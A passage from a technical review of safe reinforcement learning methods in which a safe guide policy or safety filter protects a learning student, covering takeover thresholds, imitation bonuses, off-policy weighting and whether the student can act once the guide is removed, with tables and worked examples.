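| Learned plan: narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
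| Wide only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| No intervention | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The learned plan cut training failures by a factor of more than 700 and produced a student almost as good as one trained without protection. The same plan worked for students with noisy sensors, with 2.95 training failures compared with 1,651.9. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that an engineer could therefore work out a plan on cheap simulated students and then use it on a physical one.

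The count of training failures omits crashes that happen when the teacher scores its plans. To score a plan, the teacher tests the finished student in the original task with no intervention. A student trained under a bad plan can crash in these tests, and the teacher has to try bad plans to recognise good ones. If the earlier students are physical robots, the total should include these crashes.

The interventions can also do more than a guide can. After a rescue in the landing task, the lander's velocity is zero, and its own engines couldn't stop it instantly. SaGui's guide can take only the actions available to the student. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adds that the problem is less general than the usual one, because unsafe states end the episode and so cost can't build up. That paper also uses a schedule, but of safety budgets, which it adjusts during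 training with rules of thumb instead of training a teacher first.

### A threshold that follows the takeover rate

In the lane-changing method of Huang and colleagues, the cost threshold for a takeover, τ, adapts to how often the guide has been in control. After each epoch of 4,000 steps, the program updates τ:

new τ = old τ + κ × (r* − r)

Here r is the share of steps the guide controlled, averaged over recent epochs, and r* is a reference rate engineers choose. The program also keeps τ between zero and a fixed maximum. Huang and colleagues set κ to 0.5 and got the best results with r* = 0.05.

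If the guide never takes over during an epoch, τ rises by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, the most it can rise. If the guide controls nearly every step, τ falls by almost 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Because the cost depends on the gap between vehicles, each change in τ corresponds to a change in distance. At 30 metres per second, the largest rise lets the student come 0.9 metres closer to another vehicle before the guide takes over, while the largest fall adds about 17 metres to the required gap. This is a cautious choice, since the guide can regain control up to 19 times faster than it gives it up.

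The rule pushes the takeover rate away from r*, although it looks as if it would hold the rate there. When the rate is above r*, τ falls, so smaller costs trigger the guide and takeovers become even more frequent. When the rate is below r*, τ rises and takeovers become rarer. The table follows an invented student that doesn't improve, whose takeover rate is 0.55 − τ, or zero if τ is higher than 0.55. The two halves of the table differ only in the starting threshold. For simplicity, r is the rate in the latest epoch.

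| Epoch | τ, starting at 0.40 | Takeover rate | τ, starting at 0.52 | Takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.520 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.530 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.545 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.388 | 0.568 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0 |

At a threshold τ of exactly 0.50, the takeover rate would be 0.05 and τ would not change, but any small disturbance pushes it away from that point. The guide therefore takes over more and more often once the takeover rate rises above the reference rate r*, and less and less often once it falls below r*.

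The left half of the table is defensible. For an unsafe student, τ falls to 0, where any positive cost triggers a takeover, and stays there until the student improves enough that the guide controls less than 5% of steps. The right half is a concern. The same student is just as unsafe there, but its takeover rate is low because the threshold is high, and the rule then raises the threshold further because the rate is low. If such a student later begins to drive too close to other vehicles, with costs of 0.5, the guide won't take over. Basing the rule on the student's average cost instead of the takeover rate would avoid this, because raising the threshold doesn't lower the recorded cost.

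Unless the maximum for τ is below 1, the guide can lose all ability to take over, because the cost of a step never exceeds 1. With r* = 0.05, τ could rise from 0 to 1 in 40 epochs, about a third of the 500,000-step training run.

Huang and colleagues tested reference rates of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. The average cost fell to a low level with all four, and 0.05 gave the highest reward. At 0.001, the threshold τ can rise by only 0.0005 per epoch, or about 0.06 over the whole run, so it can hardly loosen. The low costs suggest that final safety doesn't depend much on how quickly control passes from the guide to the student, at least in this task.

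Replacing the adaptive rule with a fixed setting raised the finished student's average cost in medium traffic from 0.11 to 0.28 and its crash ratio from 0.01 to 0.06, while its reward barely changed (47.34 against 46.99). The comparison covers only one fixed setting, which may have done badly because of its value and not because it was fixed. A reference rate of 0.001 also nearly fixes the threshold from above, and it still led to low cost.

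### Blending the two actions

In the methods so far, either the guide or the student chooses each action, but a program can also combine their actions. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023) does this with guides that are reliable only in part of the state space, such as an emergency routine that works near the edge of a track. A confidence function assigns each state a number between 0 and 1 for how much to trust the guide there.

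They compare several ways to use the confidence value. In the simplest, the guide acts wherever confidence is above a threshold, and the student acts elsewhere. This is safe if the guide is safe, but the student can never improve on the guide in the states where the guide acts. Another method leaves the student in control everywhere and trains it to imitate the guide, weighting imitation in each state by the confidence there.

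Their own method, perturbed action guided (PAG), also uses confidence as an on-off switch, but adds a learned correction to the guide's action:

action = guide's action + w × correction

The correction can't exceed a limit Φ in either direction, and the weight w grows from 0 towards 1 over training. Suppose actions run from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), the guide brakes at −0.6, and Φ is 0.2. At the start, w is 0 and the car brakes at −0.6. When w reaches 0.5, the car can brake anywhere between −0.7 and −0.5, and at w = 1 anywhere between −0.8 and −0.4. The car can therefore learn to brake less hard than an overcautious guide, but not to accelerate.

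In the safety experiments, w is 1 − δᵏ, where k increases by one every 50 epochs of 1,000 steps. If δ is 0.8, w is 0.2 after 50 epochs and about 0.67 after 250. Like linear decay, this schedule is fixed in advance. If it is mistimed, though, the action can differ from the guide's by at most Φ, whereas under mistimed linear decay an unready student can end up controlling the whole episode.

Daoudi and colleagues tested the methods on three simulated tasks in which the agent should never enter certain catastrophic states. They used hand-written emergency procedures as guides and trained the students with soft actor-critic. The table gives the total reward earned during training as a fraction of what the best agent would have earned if it had performed at its peak throughout.

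| Task | No guide | Imitation only | Guide acts in its region | Guide plus correction (PAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Point robot, circling | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Point robot, reaching a target | −0.29 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Daoudi and colleagues report that the two methods in which the guide acts kept the agent safe throughout learning. The correction stayed safe as long as Φ was below a value that depended on the task. The imitating student broke the constraints at the start of training with most settings, and stronger imitation didn't reliably help. On the cart task, it respected the constraints with an imitation weight of 0.5 but not with weights of 1, 2 or 5. In SaGui's student-only result, imitation did not prevent early violations either.

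The table reports average reward over five runs, not the number of violations. Five runs without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety for tasks where even one catastrophe is unacceptable.

The method also depends on knowing where the guide is reliable. Daoudi and colleagues used a known confidence function in every task and acknowledge that this may be a strong assumption in more complex systems. If the function gives low confidence in a dangerous state, the student acts there without limits. If it gives high confidence where the guide is poor, the student must stay within Φ of a bad action, however much it learns. Even when the function is correct, the student never takes full control inside the guide's region, so the guide must stay in the finished system.

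## What the student learns from the guide

The student learns by imitating the guide and by training on recorded steps in which the guide chose the action. Training rewards the student for acting as the guide would, most strongly while the student is over its cost budget. If the imitation lasts too long, the student copies a policy that has no information about the goal. If the program mishandles the guide's data, the student's estimates of reward and cost will be wrong, even though the guide was safe.

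### From a divergence to a bonus

Yang and colleagues start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given state it is

KL(student ‖ guide) = average of [log π_S(a) − log π_G(a)],

where π_S(a) and π_G(a) are the probabilities that the student and the guide give to action a, and the average runs over the actions the student would take. It is zero only if the two policies are identical. To keep the student close to the guide, the program adds the negative of the bracket to the reward at every step, with a weight ω. Soft actor-critic already pays an entropy bonus of −log π_S(a) with weight α, so the reward becomes

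r + ω[log π_G(a) − log π_S(a)] − α log π_S(a) = r + ω log π_G(a) + (ω + α)[−log π_S(a)].

Imitation therefore comes down to a bonus of ω log π_G(a) and some extra weight on entropy.

The bonus alone pulls the student towards the guide's most likely action, and the entropy term is needed to make the student reproduce the guide's whole range of behaviour. Suppose the guide brakes with probability 0.6, steers left with probability 0.3 and steers right with probability 0.1. On the bonus alone (with ω = 1), a student that always brakes scores ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 per step, while one that copies the guide's probabilities averages −0.90. The entropy term adds 0.90 to the copying student's score, bringing it to zero, and adds nothing to the score of the student that always brakes. The student's entropy weight adapts during training, so the balance between the two terms may differ from this example.

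In the navigation tasks the actions are continuous, so π_G(a) is a density and can exceed 1. If ω is 0.5 and the guide gives the student's action a density of 0.01, the bonus for that step is 0.5 × ln 0.01 ≈ −2.3. At a density of 1 the bonus is zero, and at a density of 3 it is 0.5 × ln 3 ≈ 0.55. If ω later falls to 0.05, the penalty for the unlikely action shrinks to 0.23. Because the bonus counts as reward, the critic also adds up future bonuses, so the student learns to avoid places where it would have to act unlike the guide.

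The order of the two policies in the divergence matters for safety. SaGui's order lets the student specialise and penalises it for doing what the guide avoids. Suppose the guide passes an obstacle on the left about half the time and on the right about half the time, and drives straight at it with probability 0.001. A student that always passes on the left has a divergence of about 0.69. With the order reversed, the divergence would be infinite, because the student never does something the guide does often. If a student instead drives at the obstacle one time in ten, this adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ 0.46 to the divergence in SaGui's order, but changes it very little in the reverse order.

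This order requires a guide that a program can query about any action. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) uses the reverse order because its expert is available only as recorded demonstrations. One effect is that the learner picks up the different behaviors in the demonstrations.

### Kickstarting and the fading weight

Adding a gradually weakened imitation term to ordinary reinforcement learning is an older idea than SaGui and was not designed for safety. In earlier policy distillation, a student only copied its teacher. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) kept the task's reward and added a penalty for differing from the teacher. The student generates all the data itself, and the penalty's weight falls during training so that the student can outperform the teacher.

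The tests used 30 tasks in three-dimensional game worlds, with a small network as the teacher and a much larger one as the student. The score is the percentage of human performance, capped at 100 for each task and then averaged across tasks.

| Weight on imitation | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
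| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After a billion frames, the students that imitated a teacher performed almost equally and were all well ahead of the student without one, but larger differences appeared later. The student with a constant imitation weight finished at 41.2, close to the teacher's 39.7. The student with the best schedule reached 60.8, while the one with the slowest and heaviest schedule did slightly worse than the student without a teacher. A SaGui guide is not trained on the task, so a constant weight would probably limit its student much more.

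Schmitt and colleagues did not know in advance that the weight had to fall quickly, so they adjusted it automatically. They trained a population of agents in parallel, and weaker agents periodically adopted the settings of stronger ones. This works in a game, but with physical robots it would require a whole population to explore the real task at once.

### Tying the weight to the safety multiplier

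SaGui sets the imitation weight ω equal to the safety multiplier β, so a single agent can adjust how strongly it imitates the guide according to safety rather than time. To update β, SaGui takes states from the replay buffer and estimates the cost of the actions the student would choose there. β can therefore stay high even when the guide's rescues keep the cost of the recorded episodes low, as it should if it is to reflect how much help the student still needs.

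Yang and colleagues compared β with a fixed weight and with one that decreased linearly. The behaviour policy was equally safe with all three, but the students with the fixed and decreasing weights took longer to perform well. The comparison covers only the Static task, which has one hazard, and control-switch was there to limit the cost whatever the weight, so we can't tell whether the choice affects safety in a crowded layout. Yang and colleagues also don't report the fixed weight or the rate of decrease. In the kickstarting experiments, changing only the starting weight and the length of the schedule moved the final score from 50.3 to 60.8, so a better-chosen schedule might have matched β.

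Using the multiplier β both to penalise cost and to set the strength of the pull towards the guide also has drawbacks that the experiment doesn't test. β is measured in reward per unit of cost, so its value depends on how the engineer scales cost. If each unsafe step had a cost of 10 instead of 1 and the budget also went up tenfold, the constraint would be the same, but β would settle at a tenth of its old value and the pull towards the guide would be ten times weaker.

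Yang and colleagues intend the guide's influence to disappear once the student is safe, but this happens only if β falls to nearly zero. When the best policy uses its whole budget, β settles at a positive value, as it did near 0.4 in the example of the shortcut and the detour. Suppose a student at β = 0.4 can choose between two equally safe routes, each treated as a single action. One earns 6, and the guide takes it with probability 0.02. The other earns 5, and the guide takes it with probability 0.3.

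- First route: 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.02 ≈ 4.44
- Second route: 5 + 0.4 × ln 0.3 ≈ 4.52

The student prefers the worse route, and more training won't change that while β stays at 0.4.

### Why the guide's data can mislead the critics

When most of the data comes from the guide, the critics' estimates can diverge, growing without limit. Yang and colleagues relate this to the "deadly triad", a known hazard of combining a network that approximates values, estimates built on other estimates, and data from a different policy.

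A critic with one adjustable number, w, shows the mechanism. Suppose it values the guide's action in some state at w and the action the student would take next at 2w. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. When the program trains on the guide's step, the target for the first value is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. This is higher than w, so w goes up. Starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.1, w reaches about 107 after 50 updates. If the student had taken the second action and the episode had ended there with no reward, one update on that step would have cut w by 40%. The guide never takes that action, so no recorded step corrects the estimate. A real critic has thousands of weights, but changing them for one action also changes its estimates for others.

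### The clipped ratio

SaGui's first remedy is to weight each stored step by how likely the student would have been to take the same action:

weight = π_S(a) / π_b(a), limited to between 0.1 and 2.0,

where π_b is whichever policy chose the action. The student's own steps have a weight of 1. The guide's steps work out as follows.

| Student's density | Guide's density | Ratio | Weight after clipping |
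|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 2.0 |

The program multiplies the updates of the critics, the policy and the two multipliers by this weight. The weight's lower limit matters for safety. Without it, the steps where the guide does something the student would not do would have almost no effect on the updates, and those steps often show how to get out of danger.

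The ratio resembles importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the results of one policy from another policy's data, but clipping the ratio biases the estimate. Suppose the guide goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, the student goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8, and left earns 1 while right earns 5. The student's average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2. Weighting the guide's data by the full ratios, 0.22 and 8, also gives 4.2 on average. Clipping the second ratio to 2 gives 0.9 × 0.22 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 5 ≈ 1.2. Yang and colleagues accept this bias in return for lower variance, since a few steps with very large weights could otherwise dominate an update.

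The correction would be inexact even without the limits. The critic's update already works whichever policy chose the action, so the mismatch is in which states and actions the data cover. Correcting the coverage of states would require multiplying the ratios of all the earlier steps in the episode, which a one-step ratio leaves out. SaGui's algorithm also computes the ratio when the robot takes the step and stores it in the buffer, so a step drawn again much later still has a weight based on the student's old policy. The ratio is therefore best understood as a rule of thumb that lowers the influence of actions the student was unlikely to take.

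### Separate buffers

As a second remedy, control-switch stores the guide's and the student's steps in separate buffers and draws a quarter of each batch from the guide's. In the Dynamic task, 64 of the 256 steps in a batch come from the guide.

Separate buffers make the most difference early in training. If the student takes an unsafe step at step 40 of a 1,000-step episode, the guide takes over and produces 96% of that episode's data. In a shared buffer, the student's steps would make up about 4% of each batch. With separate buffers they make up 75%, so the program reuses each student step about 72 times as often as each guide step.

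Later in training, the fixed share overrepresents the guide's steps. Even when they make up only 2% of the stored steps, they fill a quarter of every batch. Huang and colleagues instead tie the guide's share to how often it takes over, so the share shrinks as takeovers become rare. They present this as a way to preserve the student's driving in ordinary, low-risk traffic.

### The same parts on the highway

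Huang and colleagues' lane-changing method (Qisong Yang, SaGui's first author, is one of the team) puts the bonus into the critic's training target:

target = r + β log π_G(a) + γ × estimated value of the next state.

This is nearly what SaGui does, since a bonus added to the reward also ends up in the critic's target, but Huang and colleagues leave out the extra entropy. Their car chooses among five actions, so π_G(a) is a probability and the bonus can never be positive. If the guide chose evenly among the five, at β = 0.5 the bonus would add 0.5 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.80 to the student's reward at every step, even if the student matched the guide exactly. SaGui's extra entropy would cancel this penalty. Without it, the penalty accumulates over longer episodes, which gives the student an incentive to crash, because a crash ends the episode in this task. The speed reward and the collision penalty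 work against that incentive, and the low crash ratios suggest that it did little harm here.

Huang and colleagues also weight the guide's steps by the clipped ratio of the student's probability to the guide's. They state that they use this ratio to weight samples, not as an unbiased importance-sampling correction.

They then removed one component at a time. The table gives the finished student's results in medium traffic. The version without the adaptive threshold uses a fixed takeover setting.

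| Version | Reward | Average cost | Crash ratio | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 47.34 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 21.80 |
| Without adaptive threshold | 46.99 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 19.27 |
| Without imitation bonus | 47.23 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 21.44 |
| Without compatibility weights | 47.04 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 20.07 |

Removing the bonus raised the cost by about 70% and hardly changed the crash ratio. Removing the weights raised the cost slightly and led to five times as many crashes. The cost measures how closely the car follows others, so a student can keep a reasonable distance on average and still crash occasionally. In dense traffic, removing the weights left the average cost at 0.16, the same as for the complete method, but the crash ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.05. The crash ratios differ by a few crashes per 100 test episodes, and Huang and colleagues don't report the variation across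 seeds, so the ranking of the components is uncertain.

The components also compensate for one another. With the adaptive threshold in place, removing the bonus lowered the reward by only 0.11. With a fixed takeover setting, removing the bonus lowered the reward from 46.99 to 41.76 and raised the crash ratio from 0.06 to 0.21. Removing the weights too lowered the reward to 37.30 and raised the crash ratio to 0.39. In this test, a student whose guide took over, but which lacked the means to learn properly from the guide's steps, crashed more often than one trained alone using soft actor-critic with a safety multiplier. The student trained alone had a crash ratio of 0.08, although its average cost was more than twice as high (1.69 against 0.75).

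With all components in place, the student improved on the guide rather than simply copying it. In medium traffic, the guide on its own earned a reward of 30.37 at an average cost of 0.25, while the student earned a higher reward at a lower cost.

### A guide learned from recordings

A student can also learn from a guide without any imitation term. *Guided Online Distillation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains the guide on recorded expert behaviour. The guide is a decision transformer, a large sequence model that predicts the next action from the last 20 steps and the reward still to be earned. As in jump-start reinforcement learning, the guide acts first in each episode and then hands control to the student. The student is a small network that receives no bonus for resembling the guide. It learns from the guide only through the recorded steps and the places where it takes over control.

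Li and colleagues call this distillation because it turns a large policy into a small one. On their graphics card, the student takes 0.03 seconds to make 100 decisions, while the guide takes 0.31 seconds. This difference matters for a car that has to react quickly.

The method depends on the critics being able to learn from mixed data, and Li and colleagues handle this differently from SaGui. They use implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of a state from actions already in the data, without evaluating what the student would do next. It penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which moves the estimate towards the returns of the better actions. If two recorded actions lead to returns of 2 and 10, an ordinary average gives 6. With the setting at 0.9, underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, and the estimate becomes 9.2. The critic is therefore trained towards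 the value of the best behaviour the data support, whichever policy produced it.

The driving experiment is the best test of what the student learns from the guide. The car had to reach a target in real traffic, replayed from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo. The comparison algorithm, CVPO, has a critic that evaluates only the current student.

| Algorithm | Success without a guide | Success with the guide |
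|---|---|---|
| CVPO | 58% | 62% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 40% | 73% |

Without the guide, CVPO did better than implicit Q-learning, but implicit Q-learning gained far more from the guide. This fits the explanation that mixing guide and student data causes errors in a critic that evaluates the current student policy, though the two algorithms differ in other ways.

This guide is not safe in SaGui's sense. It was trained on recordings of good driving, which contain few collisions, so it learned little about danger. In one navigation task, in which a car drives in a circle, the guide's average cost was 40.4 and the finished student's was 3.2. Implicit Q-learning without a guide reached 17.5. The student learned about the cost by practising in the task, with a fixed penalty on the reward and no budget. The guide supplied skill at the task and led the student to useful starting points.

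### When imitation should fade, and when it should grow

SaGui and *OSIL* (2026) both relax the pressure towards safety once the policy is safe. This reduces imitation in SaGui, where the copied behaviour is the source of safety, but increases it in OSIL, where the copied behaviour is the source of skill. OSIL's policy learns entirely from recordings, with no reward signal. One part of the training objective copies actions from recordings with high returns, and the other steers the policy towards actions with low estimated cost. When the policy's choices are already safer than the recorded ones, the weight on cost falls and copying counts for more.

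*PACT* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, increases the pull towards a safe teacher in stages, because full strength from the start could change the policy so fast that the robot ends up in unfamiliar states and loses its ability to do the task. Each stage adds another part of the safety penalty and keeps the new policy close to the previous one. In an invented example with one state, a policy picks an unsafe action of cost 1 with probability 0.9 and an action of cost 0 otherwise, and the full penalty is 4. Over four equal stages, the probability of the unsafe action falls to 0.77, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. Applying the whole penalty at once also gives 0.14, but the robot could not collect data along the way. On a real task, the early stages are still unsafe, so a student that starts under this schedule would need a takeover rule to protect it, whereas SaGui's β can rise as fast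 as the estimated cost requires.

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) alternate one ordinary imitation step with a block of safety steps, each of which moves the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. On a simulated racing task, they compared this with the usual approach of adding a weighted penalty for violations to the imitation loss. With alternating steps, lap times depended less on the weight, which mainly determined how quickly violations disappeared during training.

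Cao and Borrelli prove that the constraints are eventually satisfied in the training states if the program recomputes the safe actions at every safety step, each step moves consistently towards those actions, and the blocks gradually get longer. The racing task does not meet these conditions because only a few states need a correction. They attribute the improvement there to the data that the policy collected during training.

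## Whether the student can act without the guide

After the handoff, the student runs the robot alone. The training record can't show whether this is safe, because the guide was there to limit the damage from the student's mistakes. What matters is the student's residual dependence, which is the rise in expected cost when engineers remove the guide:

residual dependence = cost of the student alone − cost of the same student with the guide

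Suppose a student with a cost budget of 8 enters a hazard in one episode out of ten. During training, the guide takes over after the first unsafe step and adds a further cost of 5, so the average cost is 0.1 × (1 + 5) = 0.6, well within the budget. Without the guide, the student doesn't know how to get out and stays in the hazard for 300 steps. The average cost is then 0.1 × 300 = 30, nearly four times the budget, and the residual dependence is 30 − 0.6 = 29.4.

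A student can depend on the guide and still be safe. If its cost is 1 with the guide and 4 without it, it remains within a budget of 8. A student with a cost of 20 in both cases has no residual dependence, but it is unsafe because it exceeds the budget. Engineers therefore need to know the student's cost without the guide, as well as the difference between the two costs.

### How dependence arises

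Under control-switch, the guide takes over after the student's first unsafe step and acts for the rest of the episode. The student never chooses an action after that step, however long training lasts, so all the data on how to leave a hazard comes from the guide.

The cost critic has to estimate what would happen if the student stayed in control, and it can be wrong in hazards where it has data only on the guide's actions. Suppose each step in a hazard costs 1, and the guide leaves in 4 steps but the student would need 50. If the critic treats the student's actions as similar to the guide's, it estimates a cost of about 4. With a safety multiplier of 0.4, the penalty for a shortcut through the hazard is then about 1.6 when it should be 20. If the shortcut earns 5 extra reward, the student learns to take it.

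Whether the student can act alone also depends on how the program records a takeover. When the guide replaces a dangerous action, Recovery RL records the outcome as if the student's proposed action had caused it. The value it learns for that proposal is therefore correct while the guide is there to replace the action, but wrong when the student acts alone.

The imitation bonus can help the student act without the guide because it also applies in states recorded after a takeover, so the student can learn recovery behaviour that it has never practised. However, the bonus shrinks with the safety multiplier, so a student that seldom gets into danger has little incentive to keep matching the guide in the rare states where recovery matters.

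### Testing the student alone

A proper test switches the guide off at regular intervals throughout training:

1. Freeze the student and run it alone from the usual starting positions, then compare its average cost with the budget.
2. Run the same student from the same positions with the guide available. The difference is the residual dependence.
3. Start the student in states where the guide took over during training, keep the guide off, and compare the student's cost with the guide's from the same states.

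The third step is needed because a student may rarely reach those states from the usual starting positions. For example, a student might be safe in 99% of episodes but stay in a hazard for 700 steps in the other 1%. Its average cost would be 7, which is over a budget of 5, yet 37% of tests with 100 episodes would include no such episode and would record a cost of zero.

Repeating the test shows when the student becomes able to act alone, and whether it stays able to as its policy and the safety multiplier change. Yang and colleagues tested the student for 100 episodes after every epoch, in parallel with training, for a total of 5,000 episodes per run in the Static task, 10,000 in the Semi-Dynamic task and 15,000 in the Dynamic task. The earliest episodes used a barely trained student with no guide. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would bring back the unsafe trial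 and error that the guide was meant to prevent.

A compromise is to delay the guide rather than remove it. If the guide takes over after the k-th unsafe step, and its own expected future cost is at most d_g from any state, the expected cost of an episode is at most k + d_g. Engineers can then see whether the student gets out of a hazard by itself, and the student gets some practice at recovering. Huang and colleagues make a related suggestion for their lane-changing method, that finer, step-by-step recovery might make the student more autonomous than a takeover for the rest of the episode.

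### SaGui's and EGPO's students alone

In Yang and colleagues' tests, only SaGui's control-switch student learned to perform all three navigation tasks safely and well without the guide. The comparison included students trained from scratch, students that started from a pre-trained policy, SaGui's linear-decay variant, and EGPO, in which an expert at the task acts as the guide.

EGPO's results show why the student must be tested alone. Its behaviour policy stayed safe throughout training and earned a high return from the start because the expert already knew the task, so during training EGPO looked at least as good as SaGui. But EGPO's student never became safe when acting alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that SaGui's student may eventually take full control, while EGPO's may still need the expert to intervene.

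Yang and colleagues credit the difference to SaGui's form of distillation, which EGPO lacks. Their experiment can't confirm this, because their version of EGPO had no limit on takeovers. When Peng and colleagues removed that limit in their own experiments, the student failed every test, so the missing limit could also explain the failure in Yang and colleagues' tests. Peng and colleagues' student succeeded with the limit in place, which suggests that a student can become fairly independent without SaGui's imitation bonus if something discourages it from relying on the guide to take over.

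The evidence is better for SaGui's own student, which met the cost budget in tasks with up to eight hazards whose positions changed every episode. The tests started from the usual random positions, though, not from states where the guide had taken over. They show that the student's average cost was acceptable, but not how well it recovered from dangerous states.

### A student that outperforms its guide

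Huang and colleagues compared their guide with the student before and after training. All three policies drove in medium traffic on the simulated highway.

| Policy | Reward | Average cost | Crash ratio | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 30.37 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 18.82 |
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 0.75 | 20.26 |
| Trained student | 47.34 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 21.80 |

The trained student drove faster than the guide, kept larger gaps to other vehicles and crashed no more often, so it had learned more than it could have from the guide alone. Huang and colleagues don't state whether they switched off the takeover rule for these tests. The untrained student's crash ratio of 0.75 suggests they did, because a guide that rarely crashes would probably have prevented many of those collisions.

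They also report how often the guide took over during training. The rate fell under both their method and EGPO, but it was much lower and dropped faster early on under theirs. They interpret this as less reliance on the guide. A low takeover rate is weak evidence of independence, because with their adaptive threshold the rate can fall either when the student improves or when the threshold loosens. EGPO's rate isn't directly comparable, because its trigger responds to disagreement with the expert rather than cost.

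A student can crash often when a guide protects it but does little to teach it, as happened with the variant of their method that has a fixed takeover rule and no learning aids. Its crash ratio in medium traffic was 0.39, against 0.08 for SAC-λ without a guide. The ratios were 0.37 against 0.06 in light traffic and 0.34 against 0.09 in dense traffic.

The variant still had the lower average cost, perhaps partly because a crash ends the episode, so a car that crashes early has less time to accumulate cost.

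Continued dependence on the guide would explain these crashes, because the guide had always taken over once traffic became too close. But the guide's data may also have distorted the critics, and then the student would have learned poorly even in situations where it had practice. Running the same student with the guide switched on would help to separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

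### Policies trained behind shields and filters

Shields and safety filters, which block or correct actions that could lead to danger according to a model of the system, raise the same problem. In their survey, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of doing this:

- **Replacement** swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, much as a guide's takeover does.
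- **Projection** changes the action to the nearest safe one.
- **Masking** removes unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses.

Masking is the clearest example of how a policy can come to rely on its protection. A policy network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose two safe actions have scores of 2 and 0, and an unsafe action has a score of 1 from the network's random starting weights. With the mask, the agent takes the first safe action 88% of the time and never takes the unsafe one. Nothing in training pushes the unsafe action's score down, because the agent can't choose it. If engineers remove the mask, the agent takes the unsafe action about 24% of the time.

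Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated drone that had to hover in place, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Replacement intervened much less often than projection or masking. Penalising the agent for each unsafe proposal lowered the intervention rate further for replacement and projection, and raised the reward above the average for agents with no protection. Such a penalty teaches the agent which actions the filter would reject. But the intervention rate measures how often the agent proposes an unsafe action, and without the filter, one such action can cause a crash.

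Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, directly tested whether policies could act without their safety filter. The filter predicts a drone's motion 20 steps ahead. If it can't find a safe way to continue, it makes the smallest change to the action that allows one. They trained policies in simulation to fly a figure of eight, some with the filter and some without, and then tested every policy both ways. Training with the filter included a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

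| Training | Return, tested with filter | Return, tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the best return under the filter, 214.1, earned only 31.2 without it, which is what a drone would earn by staying about a metre away from its target point for the whole flight. With a penalty ten times larger, the average return was the same with and without the filter, although the results without it varied far more (a standard deviation of 50.0 against 14.0). The larger penalty lowered the return under the filter by only 3.4 points, a small loss for a policy that can still fly when the filter is off.

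However, the policies violated constraints during testing only when the filter was removed, and then all of them did. Larger penalties only made these violations less frequent. This was partly because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would have left the area. The reward therefore encouraged violations, and only the filter and the penalty countered this. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that engineers should not remove the filter, even after training with a penalty.

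The correction penalty resembles SaGui's imitation bonus, since both discourage the learner from differing from a safer controller. The penalty keeps its full weight until training ends, whereas SaGui's bonus fades as the student becomes safe. On the drone, the policy remained dependent on the filter when the penalty's weight was too small. This is a reason to test SaGui's student again after the bonus has faded, not only while the multiplier is high.

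Newer work on shields mostly assumes that the shield stays in place. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses data to learn a set of possible dynamics and permits only policies that are safe under all of them, so its guarantee holds with high confidence during and after learning. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shielded agent in a grid world learned to reach its goal without being caught by an adversary. The shield let the agent concentrate on the task without having to discover how to avoid the adversary. This is a disadvantage for an agent that will later lose its shield, because it will then have to avoid the adversary itself. Training without a shield doesn't necessarily prepare an agent better. In a similar task with lava, an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but violated the safety constraint throughout training.

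### Removing the guide or keeping it as a backup

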